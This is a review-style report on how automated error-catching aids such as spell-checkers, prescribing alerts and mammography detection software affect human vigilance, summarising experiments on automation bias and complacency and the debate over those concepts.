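# Preventing errors without dulling vigilance: the design of automated assistance that corrects human mistakes

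## What is the dilemma, and where did it come from?

A spell-checker compares each word a person types with a stored list and underlines any that are not on it. It is probably the most familiar automated system for catching human error. Others include the interlock that stops a machine from starting while its guard is open, the alarm in a power-station control room and the language model that reviews a programmer's code.

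Suppose a writer finishes a long report with a simple spell-checker running. The checker has underlined "recieve" and "goverment", and she has corrected both. It has not underlined "the role-out of the new payroll system", because "role" is an English word, though she meant "roll". Without the checker, she would have reread the whole report for spelling and might well have found "role". But the report now has no red lines and looks finished, so she sends it off.

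Removing a spelling checker would bring back the misspellings it catches, but keeping it gives the writer a reason to stop rereading, and only rereading finds the errors it misses. Experimenters have measured this loss in students editing a business letter. The same problem arises wherever an automated system handles most errors well and a person remains responsible for the rest. A better system lets fewer errors through, which also makes checking for them seem less worthwhile.

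### Errors of the person and errors of the assistant

In this report, an *assistant* is any automated system that detects, prevents or corrects a person's errors. The *operator* is the person who does the task and is responsible for its result.

Psychologists sort human errors by where they arise. In a *slip*, a person intends the right thing but does something else, as when a writer who knows how to spell "roll-out" types "role-out". In a *mistake*, the intention itself is wrong, as when she types "role-out" because she believes the expression comes from "role". Rereading can expose the slip, because the text differs from what she meant to write. It does little against the mistake, because the text matches what she meant, so someone or something else has to notice it.

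The assistant also makes errors. A *miss* is an error that it does not flag, such as "role". A *false alarm* is a flag or correction where nothing was wrong, such as a red line under a correctly spelled surname. Either can lead the operator to make an error. She makes an *omission error* when she fails to act on a problem because the assistant did not flag it, and a *commission error* when she follows wrong advice.

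| | The word is wrong | The word is right |
|---|---|---|
| **The checker flags it** | Correct detection | False alarm; changing the word is a commission error |
| **The checker does not flag it** | Miss; leaving the word is an omission error | Correct silence |

A commission error can also follow a correct detection, as when the checker rightly underlines "definatly" and the writer accepts "defiantly" in its place.

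*Reliability* is the share of cases that the assistant handles correctly. A single figure can mislead because correct words usually far outnumber wrong ones. In a text of 10,000 words with 50 misspellings, a checker that never flagged anything would handle 99.5 per cent of the words correctly but catch none of the misspellings. Misses and false alarms therefore need to be counted separately.

*Vigilance* is an operator's sustained attention to rare signals that something is wrong. In *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) distinguish it from arousal, a general readiness to react, and from the more intensive attention that rush-hour city traffic requires. Their example of vigilance is driving down a long, straight highway with almost no other cars.

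*Complacency* means checking an automated system less than is warranted, and so noticing its failures late or not at all. Someone who only occasionally checks a system that almost never fails may be dividing her time sensibly, and missing one failure does not prove that she was complacent.

*Automation bias* means using an automated system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Researchers disagree about how to distinguish it from complacency. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, by Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, links automation bias to incorrect advice and complacency to missing advice. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) instead attributes both omission and commission errors to automation bias, and treats automation bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to each. Parasuraman and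 Riley use a broader term, "misuse", for overreliance on automation, which can lead to monitoring failures or biased decisions. The wider sense of automation bias suits the spell-checker better, because a writer who assumes that an unmarked page has no errors is relying on the checker much as she does when she trusts its red lines.

### Watching for rare signals

Research on vigilance began during the Second World War. Hemmerich and colleagues recount that British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, and that the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission in 1943 to find out why. He published his first results in 1948.

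Mackworth built a task that kept little of radar work except its monotony. In the set-up Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, a 6-inch pointer moved round a plain white surface, covering the same distance every second except when it occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which happened 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. By the second half-hour they were missing many more skips than at the start, and their detection stayed low for the rest of the two-hour watch.

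Mackworth also varied the conditions. A 30-minute break after the first half-hour restored performance completely. Participants who were waiting for a telephone call did worse overall, but improved sharply when the call came, an hour in, with a message encouraging them to try harder. Mackworth warned others to expect more signals when a second display supposedly showed an aircraft entering a danger zone, but the warning had no effect.

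The call combined an interruption with an exhortation, so it alone cannot show which of the two worked. The failure of the danger-zone warning suggests that the interruption did. Klein and Feltmate (2025) read Mackworth's results the same way in *The vigilance decrement*, concluding that salient interruptions and performance feedback reduced the decline, while urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. A line of text asking users to check the output carefully may therefore not be enough to solve the problem.

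Why detection falls is still in dispute after more than 75 years. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, allows for two causes. One is a loss of *sensitivity*, written d′, which measures how well the watcher tells signals from everything else. If H is the share of signals that she reports and F is the share of non-signals that she reports wrongly, then

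d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a proportion into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. The other possible cause is a stricter *criterion*: she wants more evidence before she reports anything.

A watcher who reports 80 per cent of signals and raises a false alarm on 10 per cent of non-signals has a d′ of about 2.1. If she becomes more cautious but can still tell signals from non-signals equally well, her d′ stays the same, and a drop in false alarms to 5 per cent comes with a drop in detections to about 68 per cent. If her detections fall to 68 per cent while her false alarms stay at 10 per cent, her d′ has dropped to about 1.8, which means she is telling signals from non-signals less well.

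The evidence conflicted from the start. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory found a stricter criterion, while J. Mackworth and Taylor found a loss of sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues later argued that part of the problem is that watchers in many experiments raise hardly any false alarms. Since false alarms cannot fall much further, growing caution shows up only as missed detections, which looks like a loss of sensitivity. A third possibility is that people stop paying attention for stretches and report nothing. Klein and Feltmate conclude that some of the measured loss of sensitivity is an artefact of this kind, but they think it is unwarranted to rule out a real loss in every task.

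The three accounts describe different failures by the writer. She may reread and no longer see the wrong word, she may see something odd and let it pass, or she may not really be reading.

One explanation for the stricter criterion is that people seem to start a watch expecting too many signals, and then lower their rate of reporting towards the true rate. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this idea. If this holds outside the laboratory, an assistant causes some of the decline by catching errors, because it leaves fewer for people to find. If a writer makes 40 misspellings in a report and a checker flags 38 of them, she has only two left to find, and she will learn from experience that unmarked text almost never contains any.

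The clock is a poor model of some kinds of work, though. Someone rereading her own report, for example, sets her own pace and has sentences to think about. Early critics pointed out that more realistic simulations of radar and sonar search did not show the same fall, and Klein and Feltmate concede that much of the research seems unrealistic. Mackworth's result applies most directly to people whose whole job is watching, and automation has created many more such jobs.

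### What automation leaves to the operator

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, examined those jobs in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about process plants, with examples from the flight deck. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had led managers, designers and regulators to call for removing human operators from such systems. Strauch, in the 2017 retrospective *Ironies of Automation: Still Unresolved After All These Years*, counts Bainbridge's paper among those that explained why doing so would make matters worse.

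Her argument starts from the designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate him. But the designer makes errors too, and these cause trouble in operation. The designer also cannot automate everything, so the operator is left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that were too hard to automate, not ones chosen because people are good at them. The spell-checker is a small example. Matching words against a list was easy to automate, but judging whether "role" makes sense in the sentence was harder, so that stayed with the writer.

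In an automated plant, operators are left to monitor the system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argues that automation undermines their ability to do both. Manual skill fades without use. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it oscillate around the target. Experienced operators who have spent their time monitoring may have become inexperienced. Their knowledge of the plant fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. They also lack the running picture of the plant's current state that comes from controlling it, which manual operators sometimes arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build. Operators of an automated plant may have to act at once when something unusual has gone wrong, so they need more skill than average.

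Monitoring an automated plant is difficult. Bainbridge cites Mackworth's finding that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but someone still has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log does not ensure that they will notice, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A deeper difficulty is that the computer is there because it decides faster and on more information than a person can, so the operator cannot check its decisions as they happen. He can only judge whether they look acceptable, and he has little basis for doing so if human judgement was inadequate to the task in the first place.

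Bainbridge adds that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond control, and she says automatic systems should "fail obviously". A spell-checker's misses are not obvious, because it leaves a misused "role" unmarked, like the correct words around it.

Her paper bases its argument on other people's studies and reports no new experiment. Strauch counted 1,800 works citing it by November 2016, but that influence does not prove it right. Some of its claims already had direct support when it was published. Strauch describes an earlier study by Wickens and Kessel in which people detected system failures better when controlling the system by hand than when monitoring its automation. Other claims apply only loosely to everyday assistants. A writer with a spell-checker still composes every sentence, so she gets far more practice than a plant operator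 does, and she rarely has to take over within seconds.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reply, extends Bainbridge's case. It criticises the habit of treating variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control. It calls this variability an asset and says that few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. Applied to error-catching, this means that the person who types "role" is also the only one who can tell that it is wrong. An assistant designed solely around her errors can weaken her ability to catch them.

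### Attention, skill and trust

Vigilance research and Bainbridge's paper describe several effects that people often confuse. Any of three causes can produce the same overlooked "role", and each takes effect at a different speed.

*Attention* can drop immediately. A writer who switches the checker on in the morning may reread less that afternoon, even though she could still spot an error like "role" as easily as she could the day before. Because she still has the ability and has only stopped looking, the remedy is to rearrange the work, with breaks or with steps that make her look.

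*Skill* fades over months or years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. The remedy is practice without the assistant, because paying closer attention does not help a person who can no longer recognise the error.

*Trust* is a belief about the assistant, and it can be wrong from the first day. The writer may think that the checker catches wrong words as well as misspelled ones. Correcting that belief takes accurate information about where the assistant fails and experience of its failures, not rest or more spelling practice.

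A simple trial would help to tell the causes apart. The writer first proofreads a page with the checker off. If she finds "role", her skill is intact and the problem is attention or trust. She then turns the checker back on and is told that it doesn't catch real words used in the wrong place. If she starts rereading, she had trusted it too much. If she accepts the warning but still doesn't reread, the problem is attention.

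According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention. A writer with a deadline may know exactly what her checker misses and still not reread her work. The causes also reinforce one another, since too much trust leads to less checking, which means less practice and fewer chances to discover that the trust was misplaced.

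Remedies can also work against one another. Designers often propose to keep operators alert by artificially increasing the number of signals. Bainbridge warned against doing this by making the computer fail more often, because operators would then stop trusting it. She also cited a study by Ephrath in which computer aid made a system perform worse because the operators still made every decision themselves and checking the computer added to their work.

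## Do people stop checking a system that is usually right?

Gawron's *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (2019) reviews an analysis by Jones and Endsley of 143 incidents from 1986 to 1992 that pilots reported to a US aviation reporting system. Crews lost track of their situation mainly by failing to monitor, most often because another task distracted them. Jones and Endsley counted over-reliance on automation separately, and it came up less often.

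Incident reports can't show whether automation itself reduces checking, though, because they don't include how often the same crews would have missed the same signs while doing the work by hand. To find out, an experimenter has to present the same events to people with and without automation, or change only how the automation behaves.

### The 1993 experiment

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people in two experiments with a simple flight simulation on a personal computer. In the main experiment, each participant had three tasks at once: keeping a marker on a target with a joystick, managing the fuel supply, and monitoring the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. Participants did the first two by hand. An automatic routine handled the malfunctions, and participants had to step in only when it failed to detect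 one. The malfunctions it missed therefore tested whether participants were still monitoring the systems.

The researchers varied the percentage of malfunctions that the routine detected. For some participants it stayed at about 88 per cent throughout the four half-hour sessions, and for others at little more than half. For the rest it switched between these two levels every ten minutes.

Participants detected 33 per cent of failures when the automated routine's reliability was constant and 82 per cent when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In the other experiment, participants had no tracking or fuel tasks and only had to watch for malfunctions. They detected close to 100 per cent of them, whether or not the reliability varied.

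This effect is large, but it is narrower than the usual summary, that reliable automation makes people complacent. The 33 per cent figure covers both participants whose routine was consistently good and those whose routine was consistently poor. Participants whose routine switched between the two levels spent half their time with each, so they met about as many failures as the average participant with a constant routine. The groups differed in whether the routine's reliability changed. The poor routine was hardly "usually right", since it missed nearly half of all malfunctions, yet its users are part of the group that stopped noticing failures.

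According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues, 2019), a 1993 study by May and others found that people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable. But even with the least reliable automation, they detected fewer than people who did the whole job by hand. People seem to check less when they have an assistant, and less still when the assistant is more reliable.

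### Rarer failures and experienced operators

People can miss automation failures even when failures are rare. In *Monitoring an automated system for a single failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a half-hour session. Only about half of the participants who had several tasks to do noticed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it late in the session than early. The 1993 participants met failures in every session, so their results alone may not apply to people who monitor real systems, which may run for months without a failure. Each person in the 1996 study contributed only one hit or miss, so the exact proportion is uncertain, but the direction agrees with the earlier finding.

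Bagheri and Jamieson repeated the 1993 set-up in 2004 and recorded where people looked. People again detected failures poorly when the automation's reliability was high and constant. In related work, they found that the problem was worse when people had no explanation of the automation's behaviour. A participant who knows that the automation sometimes fails, but not when it is likely to, can't save her checking for those times.

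Most of this work tested students or other novices, but the effect has also appeared in experienced professionals. In *Automation in future air traffic management* (2005), Metzger and Parasuraman gave experienced air traffic controllers an aid that warned them when aircraft were on course to come too close to each other. When the aid missed a conflict, the controllers were less likely to find it than controllers working without the aid. Eye-tracking showed that those who missed the conflict had looked less at the part of the screen where they could have seen it. The study did not assign controllers to look more or less, so those who looked less may have differed in other ways too. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes from the wider literature that neither expertise nor simple practice removes the effect.

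### A study that found almost nothing

Thackray and Touchstone, of the US Federal Aviation Administration, had looked for the same effect before the 1993 experiment and mostly failed to find it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (1989), 40 students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, each aircraft labelled with its altitude and speed. Participants had to notice when two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude, which meant comparing the numbers repeatedly, and when three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to see.

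Half of the participants had an aid that announced pairs at the same altitude. The researchers warned them that it would miss a few and that they were its backup. Over the two hours, the aid missed two of the 24 such pairs, one early and one near the end. Thackray and Touchstone predicted that the aided participants would come to depend on the aid, miss more of these pairs and get worse with time.

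The aided group found 35 (87.5 per cent) of the 40 pairs that the aid missed (two for each of 20 people). The unaided group found 36 (90 per cent) of the same 40. All the failures in both groups came in the last half-hour.

A study of this size could have missed a moderate effect. If we treat the 40 observations in each group as independent, which is only roughly right, the data are compatible with the aid reducing detection by about 16 percentage points, but not with a gap like the 49 points of 1993. The difference between the two results therefore needs explaining.

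The easiest explanation is that participants could hardly neglect the automated task without neglecting the manual one, because to find the Xs they had to scan the same blocks of text that contained the altitudes. Thackray and Touchstone used the time taken to spot the Xs as a measure of general scanning, and it was the same in both groups. In the 1993 simulation, by contrast, the joystick and fuel tasks drew people away from the automated task. If this explanation is right, Thackray and Touchstone's result fits with the 1993 experiment in which monitoring was the only task, where reliability made no difference either. But the explanation was proposed after the results were known, and it can't be tested on the data already collected.

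The response times are less reassuring than the detection rates. Aided participants, who left most of the altitude comparisons to the aid, took 28.2 seconds on average to find the first pair it missed, while unaided participants took 14.1 seconds to find the same pair. Some aided participants took much longer than the rest, an early sign that people have trouble with a system's first failure. By the end of the session the times were 26.0 and 23.9 seconds, too close to count as a difference. The gap closed mainly because two hours of comparing altitudes by hand had slowed the unaided group.

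### Following wrong advice

In all of these experiments, the assistant stays silent when it should have raised an alarm. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) used an aid that also gave wrong instructions, which made it possible to measure commission errors as well as omission errors. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the method and gives the scores.

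Eighty students took part, half of them with the aid. The screen had four parts. In one, participants used a joystick to keep a moving target lined up with a symbol of their own aircraft, the task that needed the most constant attention. In another, they watched a map and pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point. In a third, they had to respond when any of four gauges entered a red zone. In the fourth, the aid announced events and recommended what to do about them; this part stayed empty for the unaided group.

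The eight trials, each just over eight minutes long, included 100 events. The aid gave no prompt for six events, and for another six it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters had told participants that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate. Afterwards, everyone in the aided group remembered being told that the instruments were accurate.

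| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, of the 6 without a prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | Does not apply |
| Correct responses, of the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses, of all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aided group missed about 41 per cent of the events that the aid did not announce, while the unaided group missed 3 per cent of them. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, with the correct information on the same screen the whole time. The aided group followed about 65 per cent of these instructions. Only one person followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

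These participants relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average they believed that it announced about 81 per cent of events, when it announced 94 per cent. Their trust was evidently a poor predictor of how much they would check.

The commission errors have at least two possible causes, which Skitka distinguishes. People may act on the instruction without looking at the gauge, or they may look, see that it disagrees and believe the computer anyway. The error counts are consistent with both causes. People who didn't look need a reason to, but a reminder to look won't help those who already did.

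Over all 100 events, the aided group did better by about five, as the bottom row of the table shows. It gained about eleven on the 88 events where the aid was right and lost about six on the twelve where it was wrong, so the size of its overall advantage depends on how often the experimenters made the aid fail. The abstract of the 1999 paper says that participants without automation outperformed those with it, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) took the disparity as cause for alarm about modern cockpits, but the unaided group did better only on the events where the aid failed. The scores are also counted differently, since any response to the six events without a prompt counted as noticing, while the totals include only correct responses.

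### Where the attention goes

The usual explanation for these results is that people have limited attention and direct it where it seems to be needed. A joystick task goes wrong within seconds if nobody attends to it, while a gauge controlled by an automatic routine can usually go unwatched without visible consequence. An operator with both to do therefore gives more and more of her attention to the joystick, and she misses the routine's occasional failures because she isn't watching the gauge.

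This attentional account explains why detection in 1993 was nearly perfect when monitoring was the only task, since no other task competed for attention. It also fits the eye movements of Metzger and Parasuraman's controllers. It may also explain why changing reliability helped, because a participant who has just seen the routine perform poorly for a while has evidence that she needs to check the gauges.

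People can look straight at a display without taking in what it shows, so putting an automated display in the middle of the screen may not stop them missing the automation's failures. In *Effects of display superimposition on monitoring of automation* (1997), Duley and colleagues laid the automated monitoring display over the tracking task so that people looked at both together, but they still missed the failures. Merritt and colleagues cite another study from the same year, by Singh and others, in which moving the display to the centre also failed to remove the effect.

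Eye-tracking can show that someone did not check a text, but it cannot show that she did, because a writer can look at every line of a report and still leave the spelling to the spellchecker.

Some results fit the attentional account badly. If Skitka's aided participants had moved their attention from the gauges to the joystick, their tracking should have been better than the unaided group's, but it did not differ significantly. The aided participants also rated the work as equally difficult and reported as much effort. Gawron describes a similar problem in a 2001 study by Prinzel and colleagues, in which 40 students did tracking, fuel management and automated monitoring together. Students who scored high on a questionnaire measuring a tendency to complacency did worse at the monitoring, as expected, but also at the tracking. Their scores correlated strongly (0.71) with a questionnaire about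 everyday lapses, such as not noticing road signs, so the complacency questionnaire may simply have identified the more absent-minded students.

Neither result refutes the account, because tracking scores vary so much from person to person that a small improvement could easily go undetected. But the results do suggest that people can pay less attention to the automated task without putting that attention to good use elsewhere.

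People may also stop checking because they have learned not to respond. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer simulation built from simple connected units whose links change with experience. It reproduces the basic effect, the benefit of varying reliability, the influence of task complexity, and the recovery that follows when the operator gets control back from time to time. An operator who meets a hundred malfunctions and does not have to act on most of them in effect practises not responding. Automation with constant reliability would then be the worst case because it gives the most consistent practice. The two explanations can both be true, and the experiments described here do not separate them. They suggest different remedies, since an operator whose attention has gone elsewhere needs fewer competing tasks, while one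 who has learned not to respond needs occasions when responding is right.

### How much checking is enough?

Moray and Inagaki raised a more basic objection in *Attention and complacency* (2000). They accept that people miss the failures of automated systems but deny that this shows complacency. Someone with several things to watch cannot watch them all constantly, so she will miss some events even if she divides her attention in the best possible way. To call her complacent, a researcher needs to know how often she should have looked and show that she looked less often than that. Merritt and colleagues report a related complaint, that inferring complacency from a missed failure is circular because the missed failure is both the evidence for complacency and the thing complacency is supposed to explain.

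A small calculation shows how far this can go. Suppose each look at the gauges costs an amount c, because it takes time from other work, and each minute that a failure goes unnoticed costs k. The automation misses λ malfunctions a minute, at random moments, and each stays visible until somebody sees it. An operator who looks every T minutes spends c/T a minute on looking. On average she finds each failure T/2 minutes late. Her total cost per minute is therefore

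c/T + λkT/2,

which is lowest when

T = √(2c/λk).

Suppose that a minute's delay in noticing a malfunction is ten times as bad as the effort of one check. If the automation misses one malfunction every ten minutes, the operator should check about every 1.4 minutes; if it misses one every thousand minutes, she should check about every 14 minutes. If an experimenter counts only responses within a minute as detections, the first operator will detect 71 per cent of the missed malfunctions and the second only 7 per cent, although both are checking as often as they should.

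On this view, some of the reduced checking in the experiments was sensible. The writer with the spell-checker may be right not to reread a message to a colleague, since one wrong word would do little harm and rereading takes time. Moray later proposed the word "eutactic" for checking as much as the situation calls for, as opposed to complacency, which is checking too little, and scepticism, which is checking too much.

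Researchers on the other side have conceded some of this. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* accepts that shifting attention to the manual tasks may be rational, particularly when the automation is very reliable. It is harder to say whether the shift was rational in the experiments, and the answer depends on which evidence one uses.

Good sense alone does not easily explain the 1993 result. In the calculation above, how often to look depends on how often the automation fails. The people with constant and with changing reliability met failures about equally often over a session, so they should have looked about equally often and detected about as many. Instead, the people with changing reliability detected far more. A defender of Moray and Inagaki could answer that the calculation assumes an operator who knows the failure rate, and that someone who has seen the rate change has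 good reason to keep checking whether it has changed again. This may account for some of the gap. It is less convincing for participants whose automation missed nearly half of all malfunctions throughout, because they had ample evidence that it needed checking.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* works out the best way to divide monitoring among several tasks in a simulation where one task is automated. In this model, the best strategy does not depend on the automation's reliability. Applied to data from an earlier experiment, the model shows that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, which counts against the idea that they were behaving optimally. But their monitoring became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made it worse. The paper concludes that complacency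 does not explain their poor detection.

This model and the calculation above give different answers about whether reliability should affect checking at all, because they include different losses. Most experiments do not establish how bad a missed failure is. Skitka's students took part for course credit, and the procedure set no penalty for failing to respond to a gauge, so there is no fact about how much checking was enough for them. In a control room or a hospital there is at least a rough answer, because people there know what a missed failure can do. A standard for complacency has to be based on the consequences where people work, not on laboratory detection rates.

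### Is complacency only a label?

Dekker, Hollnagel and Woods went further and questioned the concept of complacency itself. In *Human factors and folk models* (2004), Dekker and Hollnagel argued that complacency is a folk model, an everyday notion presented as a scientific one. They objected that the term renames what happened without breaking it down into parts that anyone could measure. A crew is said to have missed a warning because they were complacent, and complacency is then defined as overconfidence or self-satisfaction, which is just as vague. Such an explanation fits any accident in which someone missed something, so no accident can count against it. It also tends to turn a problem with the design of the work into a fault in the person doing it.

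The definitions of complacency used in aviation are open to criticism. Gawron quotes the US incident-reporting system's definition, which describes complacency as "self-satisfaction" that may lead to a lack of vigilance. No instrument measures self-satisfaction in a cockpit, and an investigator can only guess at it afterward.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation* (2008). They mainly defended the three concepts in their title, which Dekker and his co-authors had criticised along with complacency. They argued that each concept is supported by a large body of experiments, can be measured separately from people's performance, and predicts performance in untested conditions. A concept that meets these criteria is scientifically useful, even if people also use the word loosely.

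For complacency, the strength of that reply depends on what the word means. If it means a low rate of checking, researchers can measure it with an eye-tracker before anything goes wrong, and predictions about it can fail. Thackray and Touchstone made such a prediction in 1989 and reported that it was wrong. Duley and colleagues showed that where people look is only part of the explanation, and later researchers revised their account to include this result. A folk model in Dekker and Hollnagel's sense would have fit both results without changing.

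If complacency means an attitude, the objection is much harder to answer. Merritt and colleagues, for example, gave their own questionnaire to 475 people online. Answers about the importance of monitoring had a correlation of −0.42 with complacent choices about how often to check a system in imagined situations. Both measures are self-reports, and Merritt and colleagues say that eye-tracking of real monitoring would be stronger evidence. An accident investigator usually has even less evidence. Calling a crew complacent after they missed a warning adds nothing unless there is some record of how often they looked and some standard for how often they should have.

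## What happens when the system checks the person's own work?

The pilots, controllers and students in the experiments above had to watch a machine do part of the job. With a spell-checker, the writer does the job and the machine checks it afterwards. Prescribing software that warns a doctor about a dangerous dose works the same way, as does software that marks suspicious areas on an X-ray after a radiologist has examined it. People who use such checkers are already attending to the task because they are doing it themselves, so they might be expected to lose less vigilance than someone monitoring a machine.

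Experimenters can test this by arranging correct detections, misses and false alarms, and then counting how people respond to each.

### Spelling and grammar

Researchers at a university in the north-eastern United States gave 65 students a business letter to correct in Microsoft Word 2003. The spelling and grammar checker was on for 37 of them and off for 28. The letter contained five errors that the checker flagged, five that it missed, such as "role-out", and five correct passages that it flagged as wrong. The researchers divided the students into stronger and weaker writers at the median of their admission test scores.

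Both groups left fewer of the flagged errors in the letter when the checker was on. The weaker writers did much worse than the stronger ones without it, but caught up when they had it.

Stronger and weaker writers both did far worse on correct passages when the checker flagged them, and the stronger writers were no better at resisting the bad advice. Accepting one wrong correction can also trigger another. In the sentence "Multiple regression was run", the checker proposed "regressions". A writer who accepted this then found "was" underlined. Changing it to "were" cleared the last flag, but the sentence now had a different meaning.

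The stronger writers left the fewest unflagged errors when the checker was off. When it was on, they left about twice as many and did no better than the weaker writers. The researchers concluded that the stronger writers relied on the software too much and behaved as if they were lazy. But the researchers counted only the errors left in the letter, so the results can't show whether the students had stopped rereading. The experiment also used only five unflagged errors, and different students worked with and without the checker.

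*Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools* (Gadala, Strigini and Ayton, 2021) gives some support to the result for false alarms. In this study, 47 people edited four passages with a simulated spell-checker, and a separate 30-word dictation measured their spelling ability. The better spellers left an average of 23 misspellings across the passages, compared with 36 for the weaker spellers, but they spoiled almost as many correct words (7.3 compared with 7.6). Knowing how to spell evidently helps people find errors more than it helps them leave correct words alone.

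### Prescribing

Prescribing errors can do more harm than spelling errors such as "role-out", so doctors have more reason to check their work. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested 120 Australian students in the last two years of a medical degree. Each student prescribed for nine imaginary patients, using a list of requested medicines for each. Every list contained one medicine that was clearly wrong for the patient, and one of these errors could have been fatal.

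For three patients the software gave no alerts, and the students knew this. For three others it correctly flagged the dangerous medicine. For the last three it missed the dangerous medicine and flagged a safe one instead. The students could consult a standard drug reference throughout. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always double-check the alerts against the reference.

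| Share of cases in which the student | No alerts | Correct alert | Missed error and false alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Withheld a safe medicine | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Correct alerts lowered the share of dangerous prescriptions by 38 to 47 percentage points, depending on the type of case, or about five-sixths of the errors that students let through without alerts. When the software was wrong, the share rose by 25 to 33 points. In nearly two-thirds of those cases, the students also withheld the safe medicine, although checking the reference would have shown that the alert was wrong.

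The students relied on the software far more than its performance deserved, since it was wrong for half of the patients for whom it gave alerts. But they had been told it was highly accurate, and most had no experience with such systems. Some students did check the alerts, and those who overrode a false one often explained that the reference listed no such interaction. Others overrode correct alerts, in some cases because the patient already took the medicine regularly.

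The rise in dangerous prescriptions can't be attributed entirely to the missing alert, because the false alert appeared in the same case. Each list had exactly one real error, so a student who had dealt with the false alert may have thought the problem solved and stopped looking. Separating the two effects would require cases in which the software missed the error and raised no alert.

A checker can evidently weaken people's own checking even when they have only one task. The students had no joystick to operate, whereas participants in the 1993 flight simulation missed automation failures only when they had other tasks. Interrupting the students with a dose calculation made no measurable difference, and neither did giving them longer lists and more information about the patient. The longer cases may not have been much harder, though, since even without alerts the students made about as many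 omission errors on them as on the short ones.

### Mammograms

In breast screening, specialists called readers examine mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast, and decide whether to recall a woman for further tests. Computer-aided detection software marks areas that might show cancer, though many of the marks are on healthy tissue. Readers are supposed to examine the images first and then use the marks to check for anything they missed.

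In a British trial, 50 readers judged 180 cases twice, once with the software and once without. On average, the software did not significantly change the share of cancers they recalled or the share of healthy women they cleared. The trial included few cancers that the software had missed, so it provides little evidence about what happens when the software fails.

For *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore assembled 60 new cases with many more such failures. Of the 30 cancers, the software had marked 10 correctly, marked 11 in the wrong place and left 9 unmarked. Twenty readers from the trial judged these cases with the software's marks. The results were so poor that the researchers then gave the same cases, without marks, to 19 other readers.

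| Correct decisions | With the software | Without the software |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| Healthy, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Healthy, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The largest gap, 25 percentage points, is for cancers with no marks. It is about twice the gap for cancers with marks only in the wrong place. So readers can miss many unmarked cancers even when no false mark draws their attention elsewhere. The prescribing experiment could not establish this.

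After experienced readers reviewed the cancers again, the researchers identified six that seemed undetectable on a mammogram. Without these six, readers with the software recalled 33 per cent of the unmarked cancers, and readers without it recalled 54 per cent.

A more serious weakness is that the study did not randomly assign readers to use the software. Those who used it also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy women. The difference for correctly marked cancers could easily be due to chance, but the readers who used the software may have been more reluctant to recall anyone in the first place. Part of the 25-point gap could therefore be unrelated to the software.

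According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues tested a stronger form of advice in a newer experiment. They had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones.

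Experience gave more protection here than writing ability did in the business letter. But these radiologists saw an explicit rating for each mammogram, which an expert can recognise as wrong and reject, while a reader who sees no mark has no specific claim to question. The researchers invented the suggestions and chose the error rate, so the experiment measures how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice, not how often they make mistakes with a working system.

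### Silence as evidence

When a reader misses a cancer that the software did not mark, she may not have looked properly. She may also have seen a faint shadow, been unsure about it, and decided that it was probably harmless because it had no mark. *Variable size computer-aided detection prompts and mammography film reader decisions* notes that screening readers fail to find some cancers and dismiss others that they have noticed.

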